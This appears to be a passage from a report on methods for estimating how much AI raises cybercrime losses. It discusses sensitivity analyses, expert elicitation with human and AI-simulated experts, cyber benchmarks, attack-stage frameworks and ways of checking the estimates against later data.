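| How much cheaper AI makes chatting | 1.5 times | 3 times | 10 times | $0.4 billion to $4.1 billion |
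| Elasticity of output | 0.25 | 1 | 2 | −$0.3 billion to $6.7 billion |
| Scams that defenders stop | 25% | 10% | None | $0.2 billion to $3.6 billion |
| Extra money launderers can handle | 10% | No limit | No limit | $1.0 billion to $2.3 billion |

The elasticity affects the result more than any other input and has the least evidence behind it. Losses fall by $2.4 billion if every assumption is set to its low value and rise by $37 billion if every assumption is set to its high value.

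Changing one assumption at a time can hide how much an assumption matters. The laundering limit looks least important in the table because the middle estimate is not far above it. In the high case, however, the same 10% limit would cut the extra losses from $37 billion to $1 billion.

A controlled trial can help estimate only one row of the table, the factor k by which AI makes chatting cheaper. Even if a perfect trial showed that k was exactly 3, the estimated change in losses would still range from a fall of $2.2 billion to a rise of $18 billion. For scam companies whose trafficked workers cost less than AI, k would be below 1.

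### Nine attack scenarios

Murray and colleagues made more detailed estimates for attacks on companies and infrastructure. Besides their sabotage and espionage scenarios, they modelled six kinds of attack: invoice fraud through phishing, extortion using bought passwords, the sale of stolen access, denial-of-service attacks, and ransomware against small and large firms. They broke each attack into steps, such as getting in, gaining administrator rights and spreading through the network. An attack succeeds only if every step does, so they estimated each step's probability of success assuming the previous step had worked, then multiplied the probabilities.

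The researchers measured how capable an AI model is with two benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench uses real software flaws that companies had paid rewards for. There are no data on how many more ransomware attacks to expect when a model scores higher on either benchmark, so the researchers asked experts to estimate this, a method called expert elicitation.

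The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For each input, the experts imagined AI that could solve tasks up to a certain difficulty. They gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay in between. They then discussed their answers in an online workshop and gave a second set. SaferAI estimates that one scenario costs $10,000 and takes eight weeks of work, so the human experts covered only ransomware against small firms. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five invented experts.

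#### Combining the answers

In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws a random value for each input, choosing likely values more often, and multiplies them to get one possible total. Here it does this 100,000 times, and the spread of totals shows how likely each level of damage is if the experts are right. Multiplying all the lowest values together, and then all the highest, would instead exaggerate the uncertainty, because the inputs are unlikely to all be extreme at once. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, describes the procedure.

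The simulated experts also answered the questions on small-firm ransomware. We calculated the totals below by multiplying the most likely value of each input. The researchers calculated their own baseline the same way, rounding the damage per success to $0.8 million, and got $102 million.

| | Without AI | AI of late 2025 | AI that solves the hardest tasks used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware groups | 10 | 12 | 18 |
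| Attacks per group per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Share that succeed | 6.4% | 11% | 14% |
| Damage per success | $815,000 | $915,000 | $947,000 |
| Damage per year | $104 million | $258 million | $590 million |

By this calculation, the AI of late 2025 multiplies damage by about 2.5, mostly by raising the success rate. But 90% of the Monte Carlo totals for that AI lie between $9 million and $1.75 billion, a roughly 200-fold range. The damage figures in the table are victims' losses, not offenders' income. Without AI, about 80% of the damage is the cost of recovering from the attack, and the other 20% is ransom.

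#### Main results

Estimated damage rose with AI from late 2025 in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest increase was in the phishing scenario. No single input explained the increase across scenarios. For small-firm ransomware, the human experts expected much larger increases than the simulated experts did, in some cases by more than a factor of ten.

The human experts' answers also suggest that AI changes which stage of an attack is the bottleneck. Without AI, attackers were more likely to fail at gaining administrator rights than at spreading through the network, but with the AI of late 2025, spreading became the harder step. Cost shares measured before AI may therefore be a poor guide to which stage matters now.

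In the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large firms, AI appeared to reduce damage. The simulated experts said that AI tools might mislead attackers, but part of the reduction came from how they expressed uncertainty. Suppose the baseline damage per attack is most likely $650,000 but could be anywhere from $300,000 to $1.5 million. The formula Murray and colleagues use for such quantities gives an average of $733,000. If a simulated expert keeps the same best guess but narrows the range to $500,000–$800,000, the average drops by 11%, to $650,000. A similar drop in all four inputs would cut the total by 38%. The same problem could hide some of the uplift in the other simulated scenarios.

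### From a benchmark score to a real crime

The weakest step in these models is the one from benchmark results to estimates of crime. The phishing scenario shows the largest uplift, even though neither benchmark tests social engineering (manipulating people). That result depends on a language model, in the role of an expert, inferring how much another model would help with phishing from its ability to solve hacking tasks.

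The link is also weak for the stages that bring in money. Murray and colleagues tied the chance of a ransom payment to Cybench because some of its puzzles involve encryption, and well-encrypted files may strengthen an attacker's position. They acknowledge that the ransom's size probably has little to do with either benchmark. In the workshop, many experts found it hard to infer anything about ransom negotiation from the puzzles, since a model can be excellent at coding without negotiating any better.

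Converting a score into a level of ability adds another error. The best agent with published BountyBench results had found five flaws, which the researchers ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty out of 47. They added these ranks to get 113, then counted how many tasks they could include, starting from the easiest, without the sum of the ranks exceeding 113. The ranks of the 14 easiest tasks add up to 105, so they modelled the agent as able to solve all 14, although it had solved only two of them and three harder ones.

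Some experts pointed to limits that no hacking benchmark could measure. Several thought the main barrier for newcomers was being accepted by an established ransomware group rather than technical skill. Others doubted that groups would want to attack much more often, because more attacks could draw attention to them. If these experts are right, better benchmark scores may lead to fewer additional attackers and attacks than the models predict.

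Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Their models are more useful for finding where people disagree, since a critic can replace one input and recalculate the total.

Researchers can also ask experts about a specific ability instead of a score. For GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, experts estimated how yearly damage from data-destroying worms would change if AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers build exploits that spread through widely used software without anyone clicking. The median estimate rose two- to fivefold. Such worms don't make money, so the figure is of little use for estimating crime for profit, but building these exploits is much closer to a real attack than solving a puzzle is.

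### Google DeepMind's search for expensive stages

Instead of estimating damage, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, looked for the stages of an attack where AI could cut costs most. They worked at Google DeepMind and drew on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, which Google's threat intelligence team had catalogued. From these and other incident records, they chose seven types of attack:

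- phishing
- malware
- denial of service
- man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept traffic between two parties
- SQL injection, which slips database commands into a website's input fields
- zero-day attacks, which use flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about
- cross-site scripting, which plants code that runs in a visitor's browser

The researchers compared this set to the basket of goods that statisticians use to measure inflation. For each type of attack, they considered the time, labour and knowledge that each stage requires, and how easily an attacker can repeat it against more targets. In phishing, they identified three difficult stages: researching the target, preparing the malicious link or attachment, and delivering it. They expected AI to help most with research and with writing personalised messages. For zero-day attacks, the main obstacles were finding an unknown flaw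 and building a reliable exploit before anyone fixed the flaw.

They then commissioned 50 test challenges aimed at such stages and proposed combining the results into a score for how much a model reduces attackers' costs. In principle, this could supply the k for every stage. With several stages, the bottleneck formula becomes:

new cost = s₁/k₁ + s₂/k₂ + s₃/k₃ + …

But the published results are success rates, not hours or dollars saved. A model that solves 40% of the challenges for a stage doesn't necessarily cut that stage's cost by 40%, and the study doesn't measure each stage's share of the total cost.

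The basket is also a poor fit for financially motivated crime. Much of the evidence on AI misuse comes from state-linked hacking groups in more than 20 countries, and these groups may face different bottlenecks from a fraud gang. The framework follows an attack from research on the target to actions such as stealing data, but has no stage for negotiation or money laundering. It could therefore show a large fall in attackers' costs even when the difficulty of cashing out prevents most of the extra crime.

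### GovAI's weighted set of crimes

Lukosiute and colleagues propose a broader basket of crimes that includes fraud and covers the main categories, with each crime weighted by its share of total damage. They would then pick signs of AI use or uplift for each crime, such as AI-written code in malware or changes in how many people scam companies employ. A standing panel of security practitioners, researchers and economists would regularly review the evidence and judge whether AI had added, say, 20% to the damage from a category of crime.

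A simple example shows how much the weights matter:

| Crime | Panel's estimate of uplift | Weight | Alternative weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment scams | 10% | 50% | 30% |
| Ransomware | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| Other crimes | 5% | 20% | 20% |
| Total | | 18% | 24% |

The panel's judgement of each crime is the same in both cases, but the total crosses 20% only with the alternative weights. Those weights would have to come from the same loss data that left the $500 billion baseline so uncertain. A panel should therefore publish its estimate for each crime as well as the total.

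Most of the suggested signs measure adoption, so the panel would still have to estimate uplift from them. A panel much larger than nine people seems feasible, because *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study of AI risks in general in which 214 of 272 experts completed all three rounds. A larger panel would reduce each member's influence, but it wouldn't correct a mistake that most members share.

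### Checking estimates against later data

Later data can contradict some of the risk models' predictions. In the small-firm ransomware model, a group succeeds about 24 times a year with the AI of late 2025 and 13 times without AI. The next leak from a ransomware gang might show how many attacks its members attempted and how many succeeded. SaferAI says it has not yet checked its models against incident data.

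A panel could also record forecasts of figures such as next year's ransom payments before those figures are known. If members give 20 ranges with 90% confidence in each, about 18 should contain the true figure. If only 12 do, the members are overconfident, and readers should treat their uplift estimates as less certain too.

However, an accurate forecast of total losses doesn't confirm the estimate of uplift. Suppose a panel expects $1 billion in losses without AI and 20% uplift, and actual losses are $1.2 billion. Losses might have reached $1.2 billion even without AI. Also forecasting losses from a placebo crime, which AI isn't expected to affect, would help reveal whether the panel misjudged general growth in losses.

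Insurance claims are useful for such checks because they record money paid after an incident. Resilience's *AI is reshaping cyber risk* (2026), which covers the first half of the year, reports that AI made phishing and social engineering much more effective, but that the period's most prominent AI attacks did not appear in the company's claims. This is some evidence against models in which fully autonomous attacks already cause most of the extra damage, though one company's customers are not a random sample of victims.

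### When sources share an error

Several estimates that agree can seem more convincing than they should if their errors are correlated. Suppose five sources each put uplift at 20%, with a standard error of 20 percentage points. If their errors are independent, the average has a standard error of about 9 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.7, perhaps because the sources rely on the same data, the average has a standard error of about 17 points, only slightly lower than that of a single source.

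Murray and colleagues' check of their ransomware baseline has a mild form of this problem. They scaled up their estimate of ransom income to all ransomware affiliates and got about $600 million a year, reasonably close to Chainalysis' figure of $813 million for 2024. But their assumption that 30% of victims pay also came partly from Chainalysis, so the two figures are not fully independent. The check also tests only the baseline, not the uplift.

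The simulated experts are probably even less independent. All five are the same AI model with different instructions, and their answers varied less than the human experts' did. If that model underestimates how many newcomers AI will attract, asking it five times won't reveal the mistake. Human experts can share errors too, for instance if they all read the same security company's report.

A Bayesian network can take some of these connections into account. It is a diagram of linked probabilities in which evidence about one quantity changes the estimates of others. If two indicators depend on the same company's data, the network can link both to a possible error in that data, so that the second indicator changes the estimate less. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson et al., 2026) applies this approach to AI-enabled attacks, with phishing as a case study.

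Correlation between a model's inputs also affects its estimate. Suppose there are either 10 or 20 attackers, each making one attempt, and their success rate is either 5% or 15%, with both values of each input equally likely. If the two inputs are independent, the expected number of successes is 1.5. If high success rates attract more attackers, so that 20 attackers always have the 15% rate, it rises to 1.75. If more attackers lead companies to improve their defences, so that 20 attackers always have the 5% rate, it falls to 1.25. Murray and colleagues treat their inputs as independent, so their simulation leaves out both effects.
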